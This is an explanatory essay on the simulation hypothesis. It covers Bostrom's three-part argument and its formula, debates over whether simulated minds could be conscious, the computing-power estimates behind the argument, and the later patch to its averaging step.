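# The simulation hypothesis: its coherence, its testability and its bearing on scepticism

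## What the simulation hypothesis says

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that the world we perceive, and perhaps our own minds too, is part of a program running on a computer that somebody built. By 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published on the subject, philosophers had been asking for more than two thousand years whether the world is as it seems. Novelists and at least one roboticist had also described simulated worlds in some detail. Bostrom's paper changed the discussion by giving a reason to think the hypothesis might be true, beyond the fact that nobody could rule it out.

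In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers explains that a person is in a simulation if her senses take their input from it and her actions have their effects in it. Being in a simulation therefore does not depend on location. Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix* (1999), lives in one although he lies in a pod with a cable in his head and his brain is not part of any program.

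Ruth sits in her kitchen and sees a cup on the table. If the simulation hypothesis is false, the usual account of how she sees it is correct. Light bounces off the cup into her eyes, and her retinas send signals along the optic nerves to her brain. Her kitchen is then part of base reality, the level of reality that is not itself simulated. If the hypothesis is true, base reality contains the computer that ultimately runs the simulation. Its physics need not resemble ours, and there may be several levels between it and her kitchen. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, points out that simulated people could build simulated computers and run simulations of their own, much as one virtual machine can run inside another.

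The hypothesis does not specify who runs the computer or why. Bostrom focuses on ancestor simulations, which reproduce the mental history of people like the simulators' ancestors, because his argument is strongest for them. But the hypothesis would also be true if the simulators were nothing like us.

The simulation hypothesis is often confused with two related ideas. The first is digital physics, which the engineer Konrad Zuse proposed in 1969. It holds that the universe is fundamentally a computation, so Ruth's cup consists of bits in the way that it consists of atoms, and nobody need have written the program. The second is the belief that beings outside space and time created the world, which most religious people hold without reference to computers. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues that the simulation hypothesis amounts to both ideas plus the claim that the creators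 designed the computation to simulate a world. If Ruth has a brain outside the simulation, the hypothesis also implies that her mind lies outside the space she perceives. A discovery that space comes in discrete units might therefore favour digital physics without providing any evidence of creators.

### The hypothesis and the argument

Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations, or almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated. A posthuman civilisation is one that has acquired most of the technology physical law allows. Only the third claim leads to the simulation hypothesis, so someone who expects civilisations like ours to destroy themselves can accept the argument and still think the hypothesis false.

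Bostrom has never asserted that the hypothesis is true. In 2003 he thought it sensible to spread one's credence, or degree of belief, roughly evenly over the three claims. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) calls the argument basically sound and gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability", but declines to name a figure, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He adds that people often accept the argument on first hearing and say that one of the three claims is obviously the true one, but disagree about which.

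One can also accept that most people like us are simulated without concluding that we probably are. In *The Simulation Argument*, his online index of the debate, Bostrom notes that the philosopher Brian Weatherson takes this position. Bostrom defends the inference but does not accept that most people like us are simulated.

Even careful writers can miss the distinction. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, summarises Bostrom as arguing from large numbers of simulated minds to the conclusion that the reader is probably one of them, and omits his other two options.

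### Credence, prior and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1, or 100% (certainty that it is true). Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports that Chalmers's credence in the simulation hypothesis is about 25%, a figure that can be used to illustrate how a credence should change.

Suppose that 25 of 100 people in Ruth's position are simulated. If Ruth knows this and nothing else relevant, her prior (the credence a hypothesis deserves before one counts the evidence in question) is 25%. Now her cup flickers out of sight for a second. Suppose that this happens to 20 of the 25 simulated people and, because of tired eyes and bad lamps, to 30 of the other 75. Of the 50 people who have seen a flicker, 20 are simulated, so Ruth's credence that she is simulated should rise to 40%.

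The numbers are invented, but in general an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here 80% to 40%. If 60 of the 75 unsimulated people had seen the flicker, the rate would have been 80% in both groups and Ruth's credence would have stayed at 25%. Much of the dispute about testing the simulation hypothesis concerns cases like this, where the observation is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. If a competent simulation would show Ruth a steady cup just as often as base reality would, seeing a steady cup should not change her credence.

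Prior probabilities are harder to obtain. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies to Godfrey-Smith's doubts by asking how low a credence in the hypothesis could reasonably be. A doubter might give only 10% to the claim that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible, and 10% to the claim that unsimulated beings would make many of them. If the two claims are independent, the doubter should still have a 1% credence that most humanlike beings are simulated, which Chalmers thinks is enough to take the hypothesis seriously. This result depends on the two 10% estimates, and a biologist convinced that experience needs living cells would give the first claim a much lower credence.

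### One cup, several simulations

What happens when Ruth sees her cup depends on the kind of simulation she is in.

Suppose Ruth is a simulated person, whose mind is part of the running program. The computer stores a description of the cup and the lamp, and also of her eyes and brain, perhaps neuron by neuron. Step by step, it calculates how the simulated light changes her simulated retina and how the resulting signals spread from cell to cell. Her seeing the cup consists of this process, and no brain elsewhere does the seeing. Whether the process would involve any experience depends on whether substrate independence is true. This is the thesis that a mind can run on something other than a biological brain if the right processes occur.

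Suppose instead that Ruth is a brain in a vat, a biological brain kept alive outside a body while a computer feeds it artificial sensory signals. The computer models the cup and a body for Ruth, calculates what signals that body's eyes would send, and delivers them to her optic nerves. When her brain sends the command to reach for the cup, the computer reads it, moves the simulated hand and sends back the feel of the handle. Her experience takes place in living tissue, so the scenario remains possible even if no computer could ever be conscious. Dainton (2002) accordingly argues that there may be a strong likelihood that we are living simulated lives, whether or not machines can be conscious.

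The vat case has a complication, which Chalmers noticed in 2003. A simulated surgeon might open Ruth's simulated skull, so the simulators would have to put a simulated brain inside it and keep it in step with the real one. If running a brain in software is enough to produce a mind, two minds are looking at the cup, and it is unclear which of them is Ruth. Simulated persons need neither a real brain nor a simulated copy kept in step with it. Chalmers therefore expects them to be more common, and Bostrom's reasoning, which depends on numbers, applies most directly to them.

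Simulations can also differ in how much of the world around the cup they include. In a simulation of a whole universe, the cup has its atoms, the clay has its geological past, and the stars outside the window burn whether or not anyone looks. A simulation of one planet could take much less computing. Bostrom suggests that the simulators could represent distant objects in highly compressed form and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody uses a microscope. Ruth's cup would then have a shape, a weight and a colour, but no particular arrangement of atoms until she checked. A simulation of one room contains a cup, a table and Ruth, and the factory she thinks the cup came from never existed. If she goes out to look for it, the simulators must build the street as she walks. The film *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999) shows what happens if they don't. A man drives out of simulated California, passes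 a "road closed" sign and finds the mountains ahead turning into thin green lines.

Small simulations take little computing power, but it is hard to explain the memories of the people in them. Ruth remembers her sister giving her the cup, and Chalmers (2024) asks where such detailed memories could come from if nobody ever simulated the sister. He suspects that a simulation of a room containing a person with a full life behind her tends to grow into a simulation of most of the Earth. Bostrom calculates that simulations of a single mind would have to be about 100 billion times as numerous as ancestor simulations before most simulated people lived in them.

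It also matters how long Ruth has been in the simulation. Chalmers includes the word "lifelong" in his definition in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, and his 2003 paper explains why. If someone moved Ruth into a simulation last night without her noticing, her belief that there is a cup in front of her is false, because the cups she has thought about all her life are ordinary ones, and there are none in the simulation. Her belief about where she was born is still true. If the simulators instead created Ruth this morning, in a new simulation, complete with memories, Chalmers holds that she is right about the cup and wrong about the sister. If she has been in the simulation all her life, he holds that the cup is real and most of her ordinary beliefs are true, a position he calls simulation realism. Whether he is entitled to this position is one of the main disputes in the field.

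All of this assumes that Ruth does her own thinking, but the simulators might also tamper with it. They could write the belief "there is a cup" straight into her brain without simulating a cup, or delete her memory of the flicker. Bostrom relies on something similar when he writes that if a simulated person notices an anomaly, the director could edit the relevant brain states, or rewind a few seconds and run the scene again. Chalmers sets mind control aside as a separate worry, since a villain could interfere with a brain in base reality too. Ruth can trust her own reasoning about whether she is simulated unless the simulators might be tampering with it.

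### Where the idea came from

Histories of the simulation hypothesis usually start with a Chinese text of about the fourth century BCE. In *Zhuangzi's Butterfly Dream*, Zhuang Zhou dreams that he is a butterfly, wakes, and does not know whether he is a man who dreamt of being a butterfly or a butterfly now dreaming of being a man. The story is a doubtful precursor, because Allinson (2009) criticises the reading on which it is about being unable to tell reality from illusion, and Zhuang Zhou himself concludes that there must be some distinction between himself and the butterfly. René Descartes is a less doubtful precursor. In 1641 he imagined a demon that produces all his sensations, as part of an inquiry into what he could know for certain.

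Twentieth-century fiction replaced the demon with a machine. In a story from around 1960, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem describes a professor who keeps a row of boxes, each containing an electronic brain that mistakes recorded signals for life in the world. Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) is set among simulated persons. Rainer Werner Fassbinder adapted it for German television in 1973, and the film *The Thirteenth Floor* is also based on it.

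The roboticist Hans Moravec introduced the argument from numbers in the 1990s. He told *Wired* in a 1995 interview (held in Elon University's predictions database) that future robots would re-create human history many times, whereas the original happened at most once, so "statistically speaking" we are much more likely to be in a re-creation. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec 1998, first published in the magazine *Telepolis* in 1996) moves from Descartes's demon through virtual-reality goggles and the brain in a vat to a person who consists entirely of software. Moravec observes that such a person might work out the laws of the simulation but not the nature of the computer, or even that there is one. He also discusses the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted with the cosmologist John Barrow that intelligence will fill a collapsing universe and have enough time before the end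 to re-create every moment of the past.

Moravec took it for granted that the re-creations would happen. Bostrom dropped that assumption and asked what follows if they do not. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, the draft he circulated in 2001, already has the three options, but its third is that we are almost certainly simulated. In the conclusion of the 2003 paper, the third option concerns the fraction of people who are simulated. Bostrom then uses a separate principle, which he defends in its own right, to get from that fraction to how confident we should be that we are simulated ourselves. Critics have focused on that step ever since. Chalmers wrote his first paper on the subject for the official website of *The Matrix* and published *Reality+* nineteen years later.

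The literature on the simulation hypothesis raises three questions. The first is whether the hypothesis is consistent with itself and with the case for it, since we learned everything we know about computers and their future in a world that, if the hypothesis is true, somebody programmed. The second is whether anything we could observe would count as evidence for or against it. The third is whether we can know ordinary facts, such as that there is a cup on the table, if we cannot rule the hypothesis out.

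## How a person's experience could be fabricated

Information about the cup reaches Ruth's brain only as electrical impulses from her nerves, and an impulse in the optic nerve is the same whether light or something else set it off. Scientists can already produce simple sensations without the usual cause. Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) describes experiments in which the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet stimulated his patients' brains directly. A pulse to a particular spot on the left side of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, makes a person feel a brief tingle in her right hand, although nothing has touched the hand.

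A kitchen is much harder to fabricate, because Ruth moves. When she tilts her head, the image of the cup has to shift by the right amount, and the signals from her inner ear and neck muscles have to agree with the shift. When she reaches out, she must feel the handle at the moment she sees her fingers close on it. The chip in the cup's rim must still be there tomorrow, and her sister must remember it too. No recording could meet these demands, so the fabricator needs a working model of a world that takes Ruth's movements as input. Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023) that this model has to cover a great deal, since she may blink, drive 100 miles east or build a microscope.

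Discussions of the problem focus mostly on sight, which makes it look easier than it is. Godfrey-Smith gives a hot shower and a skateboard crash as examples of experiences that would be hard to fabricate, and *Simulation Scenarios* (Godfrey-Smith 2025), a later reply to Chalmers, adds getting too close to a fire and breathing in the smoke. A crash involves scrapes, tangled limbs and a moment upside down. Receptors all over the body register it, and a computer feeding a brain in a vat would have to supply the signals that all of them would send. Godfrey-Smith allows that this might be possible. Chalmers asks whether the brain would have to warm up and shake, or only represent warmth and motion. The question does not arise if Ruth is a simulated person, since the simulation would include a warm brain along with the shower.

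### Bits and operations

Bostrom estimates that human senses can take in at most about 10^8 (100 million) bits per second, roughly as much as twenty high-definition video streams. Simulating the brain that receives them takes far more computation. One estimate starts from the retina, because researchers have already reproduced its contrast sharpening on computers. In Moravec's version, given in *Innocence Lost* (Dainton 2002), a retina does the work of about 10^9 computer instructions per second and the brain is about 100,000 times as large, so the brain needs about 10^14. Another estimate multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by how often they fire, giving between 10^16 and 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom thinks the figure could be higher if the inner workings of synapses matter. It could also be lower, since the brain probably uses many unreliable parts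 to do what a few reliable ones could.

Even on the lowest estimate, the brain performs a million operations for every bit of sensory input, so Bostrom treats the computation needed to simulate the brain as the total needed to simulate a person. But 10^8 bits per second is only the amount of sensory data that the simulators must deliver. They must also work out what those bits should be, and the computation this takes depends on how much of the world they calculate.

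Bostrom argues that the simulators need only prevent people from noticing irregularities. They can compress the stars, fill in microscopic detail when it is needed, and leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior. In his FAQ, Bostrom compares this with computer games, which typically draw only what a player can see, and some of which generate the landscape as the player walks into it. If the observers' brains are part of the program, the simulators can read them and know that someone is about to look through a microscope before she does. If people notice an error anyway, the simulators can edit their brains or rerun that part of the simulation. Bostrom makes an exception for equipment, above all computers, that people build to exploit hidden processes and whose results they can check. The simulators may have to simulate every computer down to its individual logic elements, or people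 would get wrong results.

### A hand in the sand

Dennett thought that a fabricator would fail much earlier, as soon as the victim could move a finger. In his thought experiment, evil scientists with a brain in a vat start with the easy sensations. They play music into the auditory nerves, imitate the signals of an inner ear at rest, and add warmth on the belly and the tingle of sand against the back. The victim concludes that she is lying on a beach, paralysed and blind. Then they let her wiggle a finger in the sand, and how the sand feels now depends on how she decides to move. Dennett argues that no computer could calculate the right response in time, and that if the scientists calculated all the responses beforehand there would be too many to store.

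He is right about storage. Suppose that Ruth pushes her hand through dry sand for two seconds and can turn it in any of ten directions ten times a second. She has 10^20 possible strokes. At 10^8 bits per second, recording the sensations of one stroke takes 2 × 10^8 bits, so a library covering every stroke would need 2 × 10^28 bits. For four-second strokes, the library would need more than 10^48 bits.

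Ruth will make only one of these strokes, however, so simulators who calculate the sand's movement as she goes need to calculate only that one. A stroke twice as long takes twice as much computation. If her hand disturbs a million grains, each grain takes a thousand operations per step, and the calculation needs 100,000 steps a second, then following every grain takes 10^14 operations per second, as much as the lowest estimate for her brain. That was impossible in 1991, when the fastest supercomputers managed around 10^10, but the fastest ones now exceed 10^18. Ruth also cannot feel a million grains separately, so a simulator could instead generate a texture with the right roughness and resistance, and keep a record of the furrow's shape in case she looked back at it.

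Consistency is a harder requirement. Ruth may paint a grain blue, bury it and dig for it tomorrow, so simulators who invent detail on demand must remember everything they have shown her and never contradict it. A party game in Dennett's book shows how much detail can be invented this way. The guests tell one player that somebody has related a dream, and that he must discover the story by asking yes-or-no questions. In fact there is no dream, and the guests answer yes if the last letter of the question comes from the first half of the alphabet and no otherwise, unless that would contradict an earlier answer. The player ends up with a detailed story that nobody else composed. Dennett uses the game to explain how a brain could hallucinate without a script prepared in advance, but it is also a fair model of rendering on demand, since the guests need to remember only the answers they have given.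 Consistency is easier to maintain for one player than for eight billion people who own microscopes and compare notes. For them, Bostrom has to rely on the simulators' ability to foresee contradictions or repair them afterwards.

Dennett's point about time applies only to the brain in a vat, which runs at its own speed, so the computer must supply the feel of the sand within a fraction of a second. If Ruth is simulated, the simulators can pause her and the beach, spend a week calculating the grains, and restart both without her noticing a gap.

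Dennett accepted that the deception is possible in principle, but remarked that a stainless-steel ladder to the moon is too. Possibility in principle may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether Ruth can rule the scenario out, but Bostrom needs simulations that civilisations could actually build, in enormous numbers. The one shortcut Dennett saw for his scientists was to use real things, as the makers of flight simulators use a real cockpit and move it with hydraulic lifters. A vat operator could put a robot hand in a tray of real sand and pass on the signals. To fabricate all of Ruth's surroundings this way, the operator would need something close to a second Earth.

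### Whether a program could feel the sand

A simulated Ruth feels the sand only if substrate independence holds. Bostrom assumes a weak form of this thesis, on which a computer would have experiences if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He does not assume that the thesis is a necessary truth, or that every program that behaves like a human is conscious. Chemicals smaller than a synapse may also affect experience, but only through their effect on the computation.

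The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to produce experience than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. For a synapse-by-synapse simulation, he imagined a man who speaks no Chinese operating a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man opens and closes valves according to written instructions, and Chinese answers come out, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concluded that such a simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the causal powers by which a brain produces a mind.

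Whether the storm comparison succeeds depends on what experience is like. Rain makes people wet because it is water, and a simulated storm contains none. But a simulated pocket calculator really adds, because adding only requires getting from the inputs to the sum in the right way, whatever the machine is made of. The storm alone gives no reason to think that experience is more like rain than like addition. Searle's example of the pipes supports his view better, but it relies on the reader's sense that such an odd system could not understand anything.

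Chalmers argues for the other side by imagining that surgeons replace Ruth's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which sends its neighbours the signals that the neuron would have sent. Ruth therefore behaves as before and goes on saying that the cup is bright red. If silicon cannot support experience, her experience of red must either vanish when some particular neuron is replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade by degrees. If it fades, at some stage she will sincerely report a vivid experience while having a faint one, although nothing is wrong with her attention or reasoning. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so mistaken about her own experience, and concludes that it would not fade. Experience would then depend on how the parts interact, which a computer could reproduce.

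Godfrey-Smith denies that the surgeons could replace Ruth's neurons with chips without changing her behaviour. Besides spikes, the discrete impulses that pass from neuron to neuron, brains have electrical oscillations that spread over large areas as ions move across cell membranes. Following the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, Godfrey-Smith thinks that spikes and oscillations affect each other. The oscillations make a neuron more or less ready to fire, and when it fires determines which group of neurons it is working with. Chips with a different physical make-up would disturb these details. Ruth's hand would move a millimetre differently, or a millisecond late, and the differences would grow as more neurons were replaced. If her behaviour changes, the argument gives no reason to think that her experience stays the same. Godfrey-Smith does not claim to have refuted substrate independence,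 and he describes the role of the oscillations as the bet he would make.

Chalmers replies that he never needed an exact copy. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could have fired very slightly later than it did without making its owner's behaviour less human. Chips whose errors were no larger than this noise would do, provided that the patient behaved in a humanlike way and did not start reporting that her experiences were fading. This answers the worry about tiny differences if they stay within the noise once every neuron has been replaced, but nobody knows whether they would. Chalmers also suspects that such surgery may be performed in the coming decades and supply evidence. Reports of fading would count heavily against him, but reports that all was well would prove less, because chips that preserved whatever makes Ruth say "bright red" would make her say it with or without the experience.

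Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers also disagree about what a running program is. Suppose a program stores the strength of an oscillation at each point in the brain as a number and keeps overwriting the numbers. Godfrey-Smith holds that the program only represents the oscillation, and that experience would need a real process whose parts stand in the right relations. Chalmers answers that a computer is also physical, and that its parts act on one another in real patterns that repeat the dynamics of the neurons at some level of abstraction. He thinks the question is which level matters for experience.

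In 2026 two groups tried to make that question more precise. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish three things that people call "simulation". In an external simulation, an observer interprets one system as standing for another, as a meteorologist reads the numbers in a climate model as pressures and temperatures. A system implements a computation if its physical states go through the right transitions for every input, including inputs that never arrive. It realises the computation intrinsically if those states are also real divisions within the system, which affect how it responds to a disturbance and do not depend on how an observer groups them. For two systems to count as equivalent, Kanai and Ma also require their inner mechanisms to match. Otherwise a giant table of canned responses, of the kind Dennett's scientists could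 not store, would count as equivalent to a brain. They argue that if consciousness depends on organisation of this kind, any system that realises the same organisation has the same conscious properties, whether or not anyone calls it a simulation.

The dispute is almost entirely about that "if". Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation might not be conscious if experience depends on metabolism or electromagnetic fields, but they ask opponents to identify what a simulation lacks. Godfrey-Smith's oscillations are one candidate. Another is the causal structure of the hardware, which integrated information theory ties to consciousness. Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that, on this theory, an ordinary computer could reproduce a system's function perfectly without sharing its experience.

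Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, reach a similar diagnosis about AI systems. They order theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical, from behaviour through computation and causal structure to the living organism and its interactions with its environment. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the credence in consciousness ran from below 1% to about 80%, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. A neuron-by-neuron simulation of Ruth would be a much stronger candidate for consciousness than a language model, but it could still count as not conscious under theories that require a living organism.

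Godfrey-Smith puts the chance that conscious, humanlike simulated people are possible at 10%, the figure Chalmers had proposed for a doubter. Chalmers also proposed 10% for the claim that unsimulated beings would make many such people, but Godfrey-Smith rejects that figure. Someone would have to create billions of them in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes, and he puts the chance of that far below 1%.

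### If simulated people feel nothing

Suppose that no program can have experiences. Ruth can then establish that she is not a simulated person by looking at the cup. She may be wrong about the cup, but she is having an experience, and simulated people have none. Her confidence in this conclusion should depend on how sure she is that programs cannot have experiences. If, all things considered, she thinks there is a 10% chance that they can, her credence that she is a simulated person can be above zero but not above 10%.

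The same reasoning does not rule out that she is a brain in a vat, because such a brain is living tissue. To deny that it feels anything, she would need a theory that ties experience to a body in its natural surroundings.

Dainton built his extension of Bostrom's argument on this difference. He calls the experiences of a running program soft simulations, and those produced by tampering with a brain hard simulations. He rejects functionalism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of having the right causal organisation, because he thinks it leaves out what experiences are like, so a running program may well have no experiences. In a footnote he points out that someone who agrees can reject all three of Bostrom's options. Our descendants may survive and run vast numbers of ancestor simulations, and we may still not be simulated, because nobody in those simulations is conscious. Bostrom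 excludes this only by assuming substrate independence at the start. In Chalmers's terms, this lack of consciousness would be a sim blocker, something that would prevent most people with experiences like ours from being simulated.

This escape does not work against hard simulations, which stimulate a real brain. Dainton imagines future people with implants that stimulate the sensory areas of the brain and detect the movements their owners intend. Someone lying on a couch could then live through a day in 2002, with false memories laid over her own. Even dualists, who think that the mind is not physical, accept that experience depends on what happens in the brain. A materialist might worry that so much hardware would stop the brain from producing experience. Dainton answers that the implants would only trigger the neurons, which people can already do on a small scale.

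Few people would want to spend a lifetime this way, so Dainton counts days instead of lifetimes. Six billion people lived through about 2 × 10^12 days in 2002. If ten thousand generations of ten billion people follow the arrival of the technology, and each person takes one trip to 2002, there will be 10^14 simulated days, about fifty for every original one. Anybody who seems to be living in 2002 would then have about a one-in-fifty chance of really doing so. With a million generations of a hundred billion people, the chance falls to one in fifty thousand. Even if only one in a thousand of those people took the trip, it would still be one in fifty.

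These results depend on how often people travel and where they go. In the smaller of the two futures, there would be only 10^11 simulated days of 2002 if one person in a thousand made the trip, or if everybody travelled but spread their visits over a thousand different years. The chance that a given day is simulated would then drop to about 5%.

Godfrey-Smith thinks any set-up that uses living brains would take too many resources to run in large numbers, because the brains have to be fed. He adds that the machines in *The Matrix*, which farm human beings for electricity, would do better to keep the chemical energy they feed them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would grow brains in order to fool them. It is a weaker objection to Dainton's example, because his travellers would exist and need food anyway.

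In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* (2021), Summers and Arvan cite evidence that brains are analogue devices. The size of a nerve impulse can matter as well as its presence, and neurons affect one another through continuously varying electromagnetic fields. Thermometers illustrate the difference between analogue and digital devices. The mercury in an old thermometer measures temperature by expanding, whereas a digital thermometer calculates a number and nothing in it expands. Panpsychism holds that experience, or something from which experience arises, is a basic property of the physical world, like mass or charge. If that is true, a digital copy of a brain might be like the digital thermometer and have no experiences, or only incoherent ones. An analogue copy might have to reproduce so many of the brain's physical properties that it would simply be a brain. The only people living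 in simulations would then be brains in vats, among whom Summers and Arvan include people wired up like Neo in *The Matrix*.

Summers and Arvan expect very few brains in vats to have lives like ours. People who enter virtual worlds usually want to be wizards or action heroes, while real lives are full of repetition, illness and grief, and the only evident way to quit is to die. A civilisation that survived long enough to become posthuman would probably not want to imprison people in such a world. Summers and Arvan conclude that if we could only be brains in vats, the probability that we live in a simulation is immeasurably small. This conclusion is too strong even on their assumption, because their reasons apply mainly to whole lifetimes. A simulated day trip to 2002 would end by itself, and a schoolchild's history lesson need not be enjoyable. Dainton's larger future contains fifty simulated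 days for each real one even if 999 people in every 1,000 prefer to be wizards. Summers and Arvan also concede that their argument might fail if physicists discovered that our world is digital, since the brains on which it is based would be digital too.

Summers and Arvan also raise a doubt about the people around Ruth. If she is in a vat and programs have no experiences, a computer-generated sister feels nothing. Ruth's beliefs about her sister's moods are then false, and so, they argue, are most of her beliefs about what she owes her sister. Ruth would have real company only if her sister were another living brain connected to the same computer. On a related view, panqualityism, colours are qualities of physical things themselves, so simulated grass would not have the greenness that Ruth sees in it.

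## Bostrom's simulation argument, step by step

If a simulated brain has experiences, as Bostrom assumes, the rest of his argument is a matter of counting people. He wants to know what fraction of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and he writes this fraction as f_sim. It depends on four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
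- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations. A civilisation counts as interested if even some of its members want to run them and have the resources to run many.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.

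Start with C civilisations at our level, which contain C × H unsimulated people. Of these civilisations, C × f_P become posthuman and C × f_P × f_I run simulations, so there are C × f_P × f_I × N_I ancestor simulations in all. Each one reproduces a civilisation's history up to the posthuman stage, so Bostrom takes it to contain H people too. The number of simulated people is therefore C × f_P × f_I × N_I × H. Divide this by the number of all people, simulated and unsimulated, and both C and H cancel:

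f_sim = (f_P f_I N_I) / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The product f_P f_I N_I is the number of simulated people for every unsimulated one. If it is 1, half of all people are simulated.

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. If each interested civilisation runs only a thousand, the product is 0.1 and f_sim is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

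Suppose N_I is a trillion (10^12). For f_sim to stay below 99%, the product f_P × f_I × N_I must stay below 99, so f_P × f_I must be less than about one in ten billion. At least one of those two fractions must then be below one in 100,000. So either almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, or almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. This is Bostrom's three-part conclusion, and it depends on N_I being very large. If half of all civilisations became posthuman, half of those were interested in running ancestor simulations and each interested civilisation ran four, f_sim would be 50% and all three claims would be false.

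The three claims can also be true together. In the example with a million simulations, 99% of civilisations never become posthuman and 99% of those that do are uninterested in running simulations, yet 99% of people are simulated. A fraction that looks close to zero by everyday standards may be far more than enough to put simulated people in the majority.

### Why the number of simulations might be enormous

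Bostrom compares the number of operations an ancestor simulation would need with the speed of the computers a posthuman civilisation could build. To estimate the number of operations, he multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and the 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second needed to simulate a brain. He gives the total as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. For the speed, he takes Robert Bradbury's rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet.

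Bostrom regards that speed as conservative because it relies only on mechanisms that engineers already understand. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, has designed a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, not counting its cooling and power supply. A block of these cubes about 100 kilometres a side would match Bradbury's planet. Bostrom concludes that such a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

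Bostrom's published range is too low by a factor of fifteen. A hundred billion lives of 50 years come to 1.5 × 10^20 seconds, so simulating them would take 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations. His 2001 draft gave an even lower range, 10^32 to 10^35. With the corrected figures and the most demanding estimate for the brain, the planetary-mass computer could run about 67,000 human histories per second. The philosopher Preston Greene repeats the figure of a million per second in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) and calls it conservative, but it is not conservative under the corrected figures.

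The mistake makes little difference to the argument, since at 67,000 per second the planet would still run two trillion histories in a year. Even if simulating the surroundings took a million times as much computation as simulating the brains, it would run two million a year. A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second, roughly the speed of today's fastest machines, would need between 500 million and 500 billion years to run one history.

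These figures are for the number of simulations a posthuman civilisation could run, whereas N_I is the number that interested civilisations do run. Bostrom gives little argument for moving from the first to the second. A civilisation might want ancestor simulations for its historians and stop after a thousand, even if it could run a trillion. One can avoid this problem by counting a civilisation as interested only if it runs at least some very large number. But then the claim that almost no posthuman civilisation is interested becomes easier to believe, since it could be true even if many of them ran a few thousand simulations each.

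### A flaw in the averaging

H cancels from the formula only if civilisations that run simulations have, on average, as many people before the posthuman stage as civilisations in general. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that this might not be true.

Suppose that only two civilisations have ever existed. One never becomes posthuman and dies out after 990 billion people. The other becomes posthuman after only 10 billion people and runs 100 ancestor simulations. Then f_P is one half, f_I is 1 and N_I is 100, so the formula gives 50/51, or 98%. But the 100 simulations contain 10 billion people each, or 1,000 billion altogether, and there are also 1,000 billion unsimulated people, so the true fraction of people who are simulated is 50%. None of Bostrom's three claims holds in this universe, so his argument was invalid as he originally stated it.

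Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs and think either is enough. One is to assume that, before any posthuman stage, civilisations that do not run many simulations are not astronomically more populous than those that do. For example, they allow up to a million times as many people. If simulating civilisations typically have 100 billion people before they become posthuman, the others would need more than 10^17 on average to exceed this limit. With a steady population of 20 billion, that would take five million generations, or about 100 million years. They think a species like ours would have either died out or acquired the technology long before then.

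The assumption is plausible, but it raises the number of simulations that the argument needs. Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, found that the proof in Bostrom and Kulczycki's appendix relies on a different and usually stronger assumption than the one they describe. Suppose that 1% of civilisations become posthuman and 1% of those run many simulations. There are then 9,999 other civilisations for each one that runs many simulations. If each of the others has a million times as many people, the unsimulated population is about ten billion times that of the simulating civilisation. For 99% of all people to be simulated, each simulating civilisation must run nearly a trillion ancestor simulations.

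A planet-sized computer could do that in about six months, even on the highest estimate for the brain, so the repaired argument still holds if Bostrom's figures for computing power are roughly right. But its second claim is now only that almost no posthuman civilisation runs a trillion simulations. Wehr notes that this may well be true for uninteresting reasons. A civilisation that ran a billion and then lost interest would count as abstaining.

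The other repair is to count only people who share a feature we know we have. For this feature, Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest ranking people by how close their births were to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Suppose Ruth's birth was the billionth closest. However long a civilisation lasts, it contains at most one person with that rank. If both civilisations in the example above invented such a processor, and a billion people were born near enough to the event, there are two unsimulated people with Ruth's rank and 100 simulated ones. This means 98% of these 102 people are simulated, the same share the original formula gave.

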